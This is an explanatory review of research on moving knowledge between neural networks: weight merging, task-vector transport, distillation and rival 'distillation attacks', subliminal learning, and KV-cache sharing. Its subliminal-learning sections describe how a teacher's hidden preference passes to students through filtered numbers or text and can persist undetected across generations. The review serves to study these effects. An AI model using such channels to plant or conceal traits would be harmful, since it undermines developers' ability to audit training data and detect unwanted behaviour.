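Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, tested merging on small image classifiers. They trained one network on five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and another on the remaining five. Each had five outputs, so the first output meant "airplane" in one network and "dog" in the other. The merged network also had five outputs, so it had to choose its first output for both airplanes and dogs.

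Their method makes the two networks interfere as little as possible, rather than matching similar neurons. It also adds the weights instead of averaging them. If a_A and a_B are the networks' activations at one layer and W_A and W_B are the next layer's weights, the merged network computes

(W_A + W_B)(a_A + a_B) = W_A a_A + W_B a_B + W_A a_B + W_B a_A.

The terms W_A a_A and W_B a_B are what the original networks would compute by themselves. The other two come from feeding one network's activations into the other's weights. The method therefore looks for an ordering P of network B's neurons that minimises the average of

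‖W_A P a_B‖² + ‖W_B Pᵀa_A‖².

If both terms were zero and the nonlinear functions caused no further interference, the merged network's output would be the sum of the two original outputs. This is what happens in the four-neuron example when the chosen ordering keeps the two networks separate.

With ResNet-20 at 16 times its normal width, the merged network was 83.3% accurate over all ten classes, compared with 79.5% for averaging the two original networks' outputs. A network that classified its own five classes perfectly and guessed on the others would score 60%, so the merged network must have kept knowledge from both originals. The method also worked with VGG-11 at its normal width, and with one network trained on handwritten digits and another on pictures of clothing. In those tests, the merged network was slightly less accurate than the averaged outputs.

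Weight matching did worse than plain averaging in all these tests. It pairs neurons with similar weights, but two networks that have learned different things may have few neurons that correspond. A method that aligns two networks' neurons may therefore work well for merging models with the same knowledge but poorly for combining different knowledge.

This is good evidence that one network can hold what two separately trained networks learned, at least if it has spare capacity. But the evidence comes from small classifiers, and Ito and colleagues leave language for future work. A large language model probably has less spare capacity relative to what it has learned, so finding an ordering with little interference could be much harder.

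### Carrying a task vector to another model

Companies often replace their base models, and fine-tuning each new one on every old task is expensive, so one might want to transfer only what the old model learned during fine-tuning. Adding the old task vector (the change in weights from fine-tuning) to a new model does almost nothing. With two CLIP image encoders of the same design but different pretraining data, it raised average accuracy on eight tasks from 60.3% to 60.6%, while fine-tuning the new model gave 92.3%.

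Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, first translate the update into the new model's coordinates. Their method, Theseus, runs the same inputs through both base models and fits two rotations for each layer. One, R_in, maps the activations entering the layer in the source model to those entering the corresponding layer in the receiving model. The other, R_out, does the same for the activations leaving it. If τ_A is the update to the source layer's weight matrix, the receiving layer gets

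τ_B = R_out τ_A R_inᵀ.

R_inᵀ first converts the receiving model's activations into the source model's coordinates. τ_A then computes the change that fine-tuning would have made, and R_out converts that change back into the receiving model's coordinates. As in "Plato's Key", the models can have different widths. The researchers then add ατ_B to the receiving model's weights, choosing the strength α using labelled validation data.

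| Receiving CLIP model | Accuracy before | With the translated update | After its own fine-tuning | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same design, other pretraining data | 60.3% | 75.5% | 92.3% | 47% |
| Wider, other pretraining data | 58.8% | 69.5% | 90.4% | 34% |
| Deeper and wider, same pretraining data | 73.6% | 80.2% | 94.6% | 32% |

The translated update provides between a third and half of the gain that fine-tuning would. The share varies widely by task. Between models of the same design, Theseus recovered almost 90% of the gain on handwritten digits but only about 35% on German traffic signs. Random updates passed through the same rotations improved the wider model by at most 0.4 points, so the content of the update matters.

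For the deeper model, Rinaldi and colleagues first had to double the number of layers in the source model by inserting a new layer after each existing one, with weights halfway between its neighbours'. As a result, the source model's accuracy before fine-tuning fell to 8.5%, but the weight difference between its expanded fine-tuned and base versions still improved the receiving model.

Theseus also worked between two sizes of Google's T5 language model, though the test was more limited. The researchers moved an update from the 3-billion-parameter version to the smaller T5-Large, froze the result, and trained a simple classifier on its representations. On five tasks about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from 57.9% to 79.9% with little training data, and from 81.9% to 85.8% with five times as much. A few thousand labelled examples can evidently replace some of the update's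 benefit.

A partial transfer can also save training time. A CLIP model that started with a translated update performed as well after 50 steps of ordinary fine-tuning as a model without one did after 150.

### Choosing weights by the sign of the gradient

GradFix, the method in the 2025 paper on gradient-sign masking, uses a few labelled examples to find out which parts of the old update would help the new model, without matching coordinates.

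For each weight i, the gradient g_i describes how the new model's loss changes as that weight increases. GradFix keeps the source model's update τ_i if it has the opposite sign to g_i, so that it should lower the loss, and otherwise sets it to zero. If m_i is 1 for the weights it keeps and 0 for the rest, the change in loss is approximately

α Σᵢ g_i m_i τ_i = −α Σᵢ m_i |g_i| |τ_i|,

which can't be positive. A small enough step should therefore never make the new model worse on those examples. With several examples, GradFix takes a majority vote on the sign for each weight.

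With one labelled example per class, GradFix raised a CLIP model's average accuracy on five tasks from 54.5% to 64.5%, about a quarter of the gain from full fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples raised it to about 60%.

It is less clear how much of this improvement came from the source model. Rinaldi and colleagues also tried a version that took only the sizes from the old update and every sign from the new model's own gradients. It scored 64.2%, almost the same. When they instead took the signs from the new model's true task vector, which is only available after fine-tuning it, the score rose to 92.9%, compared with 94.7% for the fully fine-tuned model. Nearly all the necessary information was therefore in the signs, which did not come from the source model.

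The sizes of the updates could still carry useful information, such as which weights a task depends on. Making them all equal would show how much they add. But an update's position in the source model is a poor guide to which neuron it would affect in a separately trained one, so there is little reason to expect the exact sizes to matter.

Combining updates from several source models gives a similar impression. One experiment used updates for the same task from five models with different pretraining data. Adding the raw updates to another model lowered its accuracy from 54.4% to 39.6%. Applying GradFix to each update before combining them gave 67.4%, only slightly more than the 65.9% from a single source. Theseus is better evidence of transfer between models, since it fits its rotations without labels and uses labels only to set the strength of the update.

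### Do all networks share one weight subspace?

Theseus needs a new pair of rotations for every layer of every pair of models. The rotations would be unnecessary if all models of the same architecture stored what they learn along the same directions. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) claim something close to this in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*. They analysed more than 1,200 models and concluded that networks of the same architecture converge on a common low-dimensional subspace, largely regardless of initialization or training data.

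One method stacks the weight matrices of many models for each layer, subtracts a mean, and uses singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the variation. Each model is then rebuilt from the mean and the leading directions. With 16 directions per layer, rebuilt vision transformers that had not been used to find the directions were 87.8% accurate, compared with 91.3% for the originals.

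Much of this evidence comes from related models:

| Collection | Relationship |
|---|---|
| 500 adapters for Mistral-7B | All modify the same base model |
| 50 Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters | Fine-tuned versions of a base model |
| About 500 vision transformers from Hugging Face | Unfiltered, so many may share a base model |
| 9 ResNet-50 image classifiers | Trained from scratch on different datasets |
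| 20 small networks that generate 3D shapes | Trained from scratch, one for each shape |

Fine-tuned versions of one model would share a subspace even if separately trained models did not, because each consists of the same base weights plus a small change. If the procedure subtracts a separate mean for every weight, that mean contains most of the base model. If it subtracts only one mean per row, the base model's main directions will dominate the result. In either case, the shared part contains most of the base model, so it's not surprising that the rebuilt models work.

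The adapters are slightly different, because each contains only the change to the base model. But all 500 changes start from the same weights and act on the same internal representations, so they share a coordinate system from the start. The weights also preserve quite detailed traces of a model's history. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) uses the directions of weight matrices to distinguish models that have the same base but were fine-tuned on different amounts of data.

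The claim about separately trained models therefore depends on the collections trained from scratch. The nine ResNet-50 networks averaged 81.0% accuracy before reconstruction and 77.9% after. This is evidence, but it comes from very few networks, and Kaushik and colleagues themselves scored the collection very low for suitability.

Neuron symmetry also limits what such a subspace could be. Suppose one trains many networks from independent random weights and looks at the weights leading into a layer's hidden neurons. Training treats all neurons alike, so every ordering of them is equally likely. Each neuron's weight must then have the same variance v, and each pair of neurons the same covariance c. The covariance matrix is

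(v − c)I + c · 11ᵀ,

where 1 is a column of ones. Except for the direction in which all the neurons' weights rise together, every direction has the same variance, v − c. No small set of directions can account for most of the variation.

Separately trained networks could still share structure along other axes of their weights, such as the pixel positions within an image filter. For example, many image classifiers learn similar edge detectors. This shared structure might be enough to compress the nine ResNets, but it would not show which neurons correspond across networks, so merging their weights would still require aligning the networks first.

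Kaushik and colleagues also offer a theory, but they say that it does not prove universality. One result, which links the directions in a model's weights to the functions it learns, assumes that all the models start from the same pretrained weights. Another shows that separately trained networks should end up with similar subspaces if training always selects the main directions of each layer's inputs, but this assumption remains unproven for ordinary nonlinear networks. *Position* (2026), a position paper otherwise enthusiastic about treating weights as data, calls the discovery "still preliminary".

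## Teaching one model with another's outputs

Distillation trains a student model to produce outputs that resemble a teacher model's. It needs only the teacher's outputs, whereas merging weights and translating activations require access to a model's internals, which developers of the most capable models rarely give to outsiders. Because training adjusts the student's own weights, the two models can differ in architecture, size and neuron order. The student keeps what it learned in its weights, unlike agents that copy one another during a task.

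### Learning from text and from probabilities

The simplest method is to collect the teacher's answers and train the student to predict them one token at a time. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer y, the loss is

−Σₙ log p_S(yₙ | x, y_<n),

where p_S is the probability the student gives to the nth token after seeing everything before it. This is hard-label distillation, so called because each position has a single correct token. It works for any pair of language models, since the student's tokenizer can cut the teacher's text into its own tokens.

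In soft-label distillation, the student instead learns from the probability the teacher gives to every token in the vocabulary. At each position, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ_v p_T(v) log [ p_T(v) / p_S(v) ].

Suppose the teacher model, given "The capital of Australia is", assigns a probability of 90% to "Canberra", 8% to "Sydney" and almost nothing to "banana". A sampled answer will usually just be "Canberra". The full probabilities also show that "Sydney" is a far more plausible mistake than "banana".

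Averaged over the teacher's possible answers, the hard-label loss equals the soft-label loss plus a constant that doesn't depend on the student, so the two methods have the same goal. But with hard labels, it takes many samples to estimate the teacher's probabilities, since a token with a probability of 1% appears only about once in a hundred samples.

Soft labels require the two models' vocabularies to overlap. When Tang and colleagues paired models from different families, they computed the loss only over token IDs that stood for the same token in both vocabularies. They used an on-policy version of the method, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. A company that wants to learn from a rival's closed model will mostly have to train on the text that model produces instead of soft labels.

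### Rival developers

Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic calls this legitimate in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), but accuses three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) of distilling its Claude models without permission. It says they generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google and OpenAI made similar complaints in the same month, February 2026. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Google described a campaign of over 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, and OpenAI sent the US Congress a memo accusing DeepSeek of copying American models by disguised methods.

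The alleged scale then grew quickly. Anthropic next accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, as Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much larger totals:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it |
|---|---|---|
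| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Anthropic says that Alibaba used the results to train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen models. Not all of the exchanges were used to teach a student model, though. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. It says Moonshot also used Claude to answer some of its customers' requests, and saved at least some of those answers for training.

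In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies of such campaigns and describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. On 30 September, OpenAI said that it had shut down a campaign involving 15,000 suspicious users. It also linked a central group of them to Moonshot. In the CyberScoop article *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, Johnson (2026) notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for that link.

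China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US government's allegations on 9 September. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry said the allegations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique. Anthropic agrees with that description of distillation, and the dispute is about whether the companies did what they are accused of and whether they had any right to do it. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can't check most of the account records behind the accusations.

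The agencies say that distillation greatly shortens development and cuts its cost, but their summary gives no figures for either. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation gave "significant uplift" in areas such as coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. Anthropic published no scores for either finding.

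A capable student model would very likely learn something from more than a hundred million of a leading model's answers, and companies probably wouldn't keep distilling their own models if distillation didn't work. But the number of exchanges measures only how much data a company collected. Measuring how much its model learned from that data would require training the same model without the rival's outputs and comparing the two, which only the accused companies can do for their own models.

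Anthropic also says that its safeguards do not transfer with the capabilities. This is plausible because a student model learns from the examples it gets, and a developer who wants coding skill has no reason to collect examples of refusals.

### A preference hidden in numbers

A student can also pick up traits that nobody meant to teach. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, and in *Nature* in 2026, that a model can acquire a teacher's trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait. They called this subliminal learning.

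Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation) tells the teacher that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. The researchers then ask the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers, discard every answer that contains anything but numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student on the rest. The student never receives the instruction about cats, but it may reply "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked for its favourite animal.

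Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but in the open model Qwen2.5-7B it appeared for only some animals. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or chains of reasoning instead of numbers. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* that the filter in the original number experiments removed 23–38% of the answers and that each student then trained on 10,000 of the remaining answers. Nief and colleagues raised the rate at which a Qwen student named the wolf from 8.9% to 50.4%, using the model's default system prompt and a well-chosen training setup.

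Cloud and colleagues checked whether the filter had missed some clue to the trait, such as frequent use of the number nine because cats have nine lives. They asked other language models to inspect the data, and they put the numbers in a prompt instead of training on them. Neither method revealed the trait.

The effect also mostly disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models. If it came from a clue that any reader could understand, it would probably have persisted. Camila Blank and colleagues confirmed the result in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), using Qwen and OLMo models as teachers for each other. After training on numbers from an OLMo model that preferred tigers, Qwen named the tiger 2.6% of the time, down from 8.4% before. The largest increase in any of the six tests was for dogs, from 11.9% to 13.2%.

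### Why a shared start helps

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why the base model matters. A simplified version takes only a few lines.

Let f(θ) be the outputs of a network with weights θ on some set of inputs, such as requests for numbers. The teacher and the student both start with weights θ₀. Let J be the Jacobian there, the matrix that gives the change in each output for a small change in each weight. When the teacher acquires its love of owls, its weights change by a small amount Δ_T, so its outputs become approximately

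f(θ₀) + JΔ_T.

The student then tries to match these outputs by minimising half the squared error,

½‖f(θ) − f(θ₀ + Δ_T)‖².

At θ₀, the gradient of this loss is approximately −JᵀJΔ_T. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η therefore changes the student's weights by

Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T.

The inner product of the two changes is

Δ_T · Δ_S = η‖JΔ_T‖²,

which can't be negative. Whatever inputs the researchers use, the student's step never points away from the teacher's change. If the teacher's change was itself a gradient step that lowered some loss, such as one that measures how rarely the model names owls, the student's step will lower that loss too, or at worst leave it the same.

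Suppose a network has two weights, both initially zero. Its number output is w₁ + w₂ and its owl output is w₁. A teacher trained to prefer owls has weights (1, 0), so both outputs are 1. A student that starts with the same zero weights is trained only to match the teacher's number output. Gradient descent raises both weights equally and stops at (½, ½). The student's owl output is now ½, so it has acquired half of the teacher's preference without any training on owls.

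A student from another training run could have a number output of v₁ + v₂ but an owl output of v₁ − v₂. It also ends at (½, ½) and matches the teacher's numbers perfectly, but its owl output is still 0.

With different starts, the two models have different Jacobians, J_T and J_S. Their outputs may also differ by some amount d before the teacher acquires the trait. The student's step is then ηJ_Sᵀ(J_TΔ_T + d), and its inner product with the teacher's change is

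η(J_SΔ_T) · (J_TΔ_T + d).

This quantity is no longer a square, so it can be positive or negative. It also isn't very meaningful, because weights at the same position in two separately trained models have no particular relation.

The theorem's guarantee is limited. If the teacher's change doesn't affect the outputs that the student sees, JΔ_T is zero and nothing transfers. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) points out that if the student sees far fewer outputs than there are neurons in the layer below, its update loses most of the directions in which the teacher changed. The theorem also covers only a single step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains that every later step starts from different student weights, where the Jacobian has changed, so nothing ensures that a whole training run stays aligned. Moving the teacher further from its starting weights makes its trait easier to detect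 at first, but can eventually reduce the share of the change that the student recovers.

Transfer is still possible without the guarantee. Two separately trained models could have matching connections between numbers and owls, either by chance or because both learned them from similar data.

### Transfer without a shared start

Tang and colleagues tested this much more thoroughly in their experiments with animal preferences. They trained control students on numbers that the same base models had generated before acquiring any preference.

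Cross-model effects can be small and occur in only some training setups, so an average over all runs might miss them. The team therefore counted the students that beat every control. To find out how many would do so by chance, they randomly shuffled which students were labeled "treated" and "control" 20,000 times, repeating the count after each shuffle.

For Pythia models that shared neither a random start nor a data order, 5,010 students passed. In 95% of the shuffles, the count was no higher than 586. Transfer between these models therefore exists, but it's usually weak:

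| Teacher and student | Share of students that passed | Median gain among those, in percentage points | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same random start, other data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Other random start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Other random start and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Pythia with 160 million and 410 million parameters | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
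| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

The medians include only students that beat the controls. This excludes more than 80% of the students in the bottom four rows, so the typical student gained even less than the table suggests. Fewer students beat the controls when a preference was passed from Pythia to OLMo than between two Pythia models, and the score needed to do so depends on how well the best control happened to score. The medians of 2.5 and 0.8 therefore don't show that a preference passes more easily from Pythia to OLMo.

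The largest gains are harder to dismiss, such as the 61 points one student gained from a teacher with different initial weights and data order. But the strongest cross-model results in Pythia often came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text, which developers normally try to avoid. In OLMo, the training did little to worsen these predictions.

The theorem doesn't apply to the row for models with the same random start. Its θ₀ is the base model when fine-tuning begins, and by then two models that began pretraining with the same random weights but saw their data in a different order have moved apart. Their shared start may still have left many neurons in corresponding positions, which would explain why Pythia students (though not OLMo ones) did better in this case than with a different random start.

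Results also depended on which model was the teacher. Tang and colleagues tested every combination of 13 checkpoints from one Pythia training run and modeled transfer as a teacher's score multiplied by a student's score, with a correction for how close together the checkpoints were. This explained 90–97% of the variation in results not used for fitting. A pair of models may therefore show little transfer because the teacher's signal is weak or the student is insensitive to it, even if their internals correspond well.

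With soft labels, by contrast, students acquired the teacher's preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, and having the same base model gave no consistent advantage. But the preference was much less hidden in soft labels. The training text didn't mention bears, but words related to them appeared among the teacher's ten most likely tokens more than a hundred times as often as among the untrained base model's.

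Removing 43 animal-name tokens from the loss sharply reduced transfer within one model, though not to zero. It eliminated almost all transfer from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one. So most of what transferred between those two models was in effect a list of animals with probabilities, which any student with a compatible vocabulary can learn from.

### Is it an artifact of low-rank adapters?

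Most of these experiments do not update all of the student's weights. They use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

Here B has r columns and A has r rows, so the rank r limits how complicated the change can be, and α sets its strength.

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a by-product of this method. In their experiments, transfer was weak at very low and very high ranks and strongest in between, at rank 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. They suggest that at some ranks, the easiest way to reproduce the teacher's numbers is a change that also alters the student's animal preferences. A student with more trainable parameters can presumably match the numbers without that side effect.

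The effect was also fragile. The Qwen student that named the wolf 50.4% of the time did so only 12.9% of the time without the system prompt it had seen during training, which begins by telling the model that it is Qwen. Switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" brought back most of the effect, while switching it on everywhere else did not.

Tang and colleagues, however, found transfer in Pythia when they trained all the weights using plain gradient descent with random batches. This rules out the strong claim that subliminal learning requires LoRA. Nief and colleagues may still be right about their own models, which were much larger and had been trained as chat assistants. The theorem doesn't involve adapters, but it also doesn't predict how large the effect will be.

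Negative results also deserve some suspicion because the outcome depends heavily on the training settings. Tang and colleagues needed a far higher learning rate for plain gradient descent than for the usual Adam algorithm. Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tuned their settings for the 8-billion-parameter version and got students that named the target animal almost 100% of the time.

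### What carries the signal

Researchers also disagree about what in the numbers transmits the trait. This matters for transfer between models because a signal that consists of one model's quirks should be useless to another, while one based on shared associations might be useful.

Hadley and Gultepe argue that the link between animals and numbers comes from arbitrary quirks of a model's weights. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. If the link were meaningful, the noise should have obscured it, but the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. On their account, telling a model to love owls alters its choice of numbers in an arbitrary way, and only a student with the same quirks can connect those changes to owls.

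This fits the theorem and the usual failure across base models. But similar traits tend to produce similar numbers, which shouldn't happen if the wiring were entirely arbitrary. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers 30 different favourites in categories such as colours, cities and animals, and measured how each student's probabilities changed for all 30. In 75.3% of cases, the log probability of some other trait rose more than that of the teacher's own. For example, a teacher whose favourite was emerald could push its student further toward green than toward emerald.

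Gains were generally larger within groups of related traits than between them, and teachers with related traits also shifted their outputs in related ways. The broad pattern of influence between groups was fairly similar across five models, with median correlations of 0.46 to 0.72 depending on the category. Zhao and Zhong always used students with the same base model as the teacher, so they didn't test transfer between models. A student that confuses emerald with green may also just be learning a blurred version of the trait. Still, the signal seems to be partly structured by meaning.

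Blank and colleagues propose another explanation, in which the teacher's system prompt acts much like a steering vector and the student learns to add a similar vector to its own activations. They could predict which animal preferences would transfer by testing which ones a steering vector could induce. Hadley and Gultepe found such a vector in students whose teachers they had steered, but not in students whose teachers had received a system prompt, even though the latter students learned the preference at least as well. Tang and colleagues found that steerability no longer predicted transfer once they controlled for the strength of the teacher's preference. The steering explanation may therefore apply to only some cases.

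In small models, part of the signal is how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues recorded how often each number came first in a biased teacher's answers, then took answers from an unbiased model and replaced every number with a random draw from those frequencies. These lists transmitted 40–92% as much of the preference as the teacher's real numbers did in Pythia, but only 5–36% as much in OLMo. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled numbers between answers in the larger GPT-4.1 nano, most of the effect disappeared, so larger models may rely more on the order of the numbers.

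There is some doubt about what the students learn. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that when the teacher loves owls, it is hard to tell whether the student has learned to love owls or has only become more likely to bring them up. Using a teacher that hates owls would help to distinguish the two.

### Ordinary text between model families

Developers who distill a rival's model train on its answers to questions, not on lists of random numbers. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov et al., 2026) and *Subliminal effects in your data* (Aden-Ali et al., 2026) suggest that preferences can pass between model families this way. Both experiments used natural-language text filtered to remove the trait, and the text still transmitted preferences to models from other families. Vo and colleagues note that Aden-Ali's team suggests one reason the original attempts across models mostly failed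 is that they used numbers.

Text can reveal a teacher's preference in many more ways than a list of numbers can. A teacher that prefers owls may write more often about forests, night and wisdom, and a filter that removes the word "owl" will leave those topics in place. Any student that reads English well enough can learn from such hints, so this kind of transfer doesn't have to depend on a hidden match between the models' internals. Tang and colleagues similarly point out that text can carry much more meaning than numbers can.

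Trait transfer between model families through filtered text is a weaker demonstration of subliminal learning in the original sense. It is more worrying in practice, though, because the student doesn't need to share the teacher's base model, and a developer who searches the data for an unwanted trait may not find it.

Skills may be harder to pass on by accident. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a Qwen teacher that was 97.6% accurate at counting letters in words. The teacher answered ordinary instructions unrelated to letter counting, and another copy of the same base model was trained on the answers. This student became better at counting letters than a control student, which stayed at 26.6%, but remained far worse than the teacher. A student from another model family, Nvidia's Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control and 9.8% before training.

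That result covers only one skill and one pair of model families, but the difference from the preference experiments makes sense. A preference for owls can affect word choice in almost any answer, while an answer about cooking contains very little information about how to count letters. Anthropic's finding that a distilled model can help with subjects that hardly appear in its training data is consistent with this, because Anthropic's explanation is that the student acquires some of the teacher's general reasoning ability, which helps with nearly every task. A rival that wants a particular skill can ask the teacher to demonstrate it.

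### Ten generations of students

If each student becomes the next teacher, a trait could persist long after people have forgotten where it came from. Vo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on only 90 examples to make it prefer owls. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers this teacher generated, then used that copy's numbers to train another fresh copy, and continued for ten generations. They did this with three separate teachers.

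The three teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The first students did so in 55.6% of their answers and the tenth generation in 21.1%, while the original model never did in 300 answers. More than half of the total drop came in the first step. After that, each generation's rate was on average about 10% lower than the previous generation's.

These conditions were favourable. Every student had the same base model as its teacher, so the theorem's guarantee about the first step applied in each generation. Vo and colleagues also chose two of the three teachers because most of their answers passed the filter. Some other teachers wrote so much text in place of numbers that the filter removed about 98% of their output, and a chain that began with one of these died out. The number signal would probably fade much faster in a chain that switched to a different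 base model, because little of it usually survives even one such switch.

The trait could also persist without showing in a student's answers. Without Qwen's default system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls. But on every test question, their activations were still shifted from the original model's in the direction of the owl-loving teachers. Vo and colleagues then measured a tenth-generation student's average shift with the default prompt in place and added it to the original model's activations. This made the original model talk about owls even without the system prompt. A developer who tested such a student only by asking it questions without the default prompt would conclude that the trait was gone.

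## Communication and coordination between running models

Distillation permanently changes the student's weights. Two running models can also share information for the current task only, without changing either model's weights.

### What running models can exchange

Any two language models can exchange text, but this is slow because the source model has to write its message one token at a time and the receiving model then has to read it. The source model can instead send its internal activations. "Plato's Key" did this with a single hidden state, but most work on communication between models uses the KV cache, which is much larger.

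When a transformer reads a text, each attention layer computes a key and a value for every token. Later tokens use the keys to find relevant earlier tokens and the values to get information from them. The model stores both in a cache to avoid recomputing them. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers, so its cache holds 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 = 73,728 numbers per token.

A larger message isn't necessarily more informative. The source model computes its cache from the text and its own weights, and a receiving model with the same text can compute its own cache. Sharing a cache may therefore save time without adding knowledge.

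### Copies of one model

Copies of one model can use each other's caches without a translator, because their keys and values are in the same coordinates. If everything before the shared text is also identical, the second copy would have computed exactly the same cache.

Often the earlier text differs, for example when two agents have different instructions but read the same file. The file then starts at a different position. Many models mark positions by rotating each key by an angle that depends on its position, so they store a key k at position m as R_m k. Rotations add up, so one can move the key to position n by applying

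R_(n−m) R_m k = R_n k.

*Agent Primitives* (2026) re-encodes positions in this way to join the caches of several agents, all of which run the same model.

Rotation can't correct for the different instructions, which influence the keys and values in every layer after the first. *KVShareArena* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026) measured the resulting loss in five models that had cached each document separately. On its scale, 0 is the score for answering without the documents and 1 is the score for rereading everything. Correcting the positions gave an average of 0.63 for questions about scientific papers, but only 0.21 for questions that required combining several documents. Redoing about a sixth of the document computation raised these scores to 0.87 and 0.44.

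*LatentRemedy* (Chen, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports that direct reuse can lower performance by up to 90% when agents have conflicting tasks. *When KV Cache Reuse Fails in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that reuse can also change the decisions of a model that judges other agents' answers.

Under good conditions, though, copies can communicate almost perfectly. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, gave one copy of Qwen3-8B four made-up facts, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel". A second copy, given only the first copy's cache and a multiple-choice question each time, answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache of irrelevant facts, it scored 23–25%, about chance. But it also answered every question correctly when given the facts as text, so the cache was no more accurate than text.

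### Cache-to-Cache

Different models need a translator. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, built one for two models that read the same question. If C_n is the receiving model's cache at layer n and S_m is the source model's cache at the corresponding layer, the receiving model uses

C_n + F_n(C_n, S_m)

in place of C_n. The fuser F_n is a trained network that joins the two caches, projects the result into the receiving model's format and adjusts the weight of each attention head. A gate decides for each layer whether to add the result. The method pairs layers by counting back from the end of each model. Where the tokenizers differ, it pairs each of the receiving model's tokens with the source token that covers most of the same characters.

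Fu and colleagues froze both models and trained only the fuser, using 500,000 examples, so that the receiving model would predict the correct responses. They tested Qwen3-0.6B as the receiving model with several source models on four multiple-choice benchmarks. Average accuracy was 6.4 to 14.2 percentage points higher than for the individual models and about 3.1 to 5.4 points higher than when the models exchanged text. The method was also 2.5 times faster than exchanging text, on average.

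Cache-to-Cache is faster because the source model doesn't have to write a message. In one pair of models, text exchange took 1,596 milliseconds, including 1,312 for the source model to write an 80-token message. Cache-to-Cache took 445 milliseconds, including 90 to fuse the caches.

### Did the translator learn the task?

The accuracy gain is harder to interpret, because the fuser may have learned to answer such questions by itself. It had 478 million trainable parameters, compared with 596 million in the whole receiving model. Fu and colleagues ran two controls:

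| Setup | Average accuracy on the four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Receiving model alone | 37.0% |
| Receiving model fine-tuned on the same data | 41.5% |
| Fuser, with a second copy of the receiving model as source | 46.4% |
| Fuser, with Qwen2.5-0.5B as source | 48.0% |

The second copy has no knowledge that the receiving model lacks, but it still produced 9.5 of the 11 points gained. Fu and colleagues attribute the remaining 1.5 points to what the other model contributes. That may be right, but the effect is much smaller than the headline figures suggest.

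In *Draft-KV*, Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026) used a stricter control. They kept the trained fuser but gave the receiving model a cache from an unrelated question. On three benchmarks, Cache-to-Cache improved accuracy by 12.3 to 15.4 points over the receiving model alone, but swapping the cache changed the result by less than half a point. A better source model also helped little, as the combined system's accuracy rose by only 3.5 points when the source's own accuracy rose by 29.9.

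Cheng, Das and Ramnath also tested Cache-to-Cache with their made-up facts, and the receiving model did about equally well with the right cache and the wrong one. That test is less fair, because Cache-to-Cache is designed for two models that read the same text. Wu and colleagues used it as intended, and their results are good evidence that most of the improvement came from the fuser and its training.

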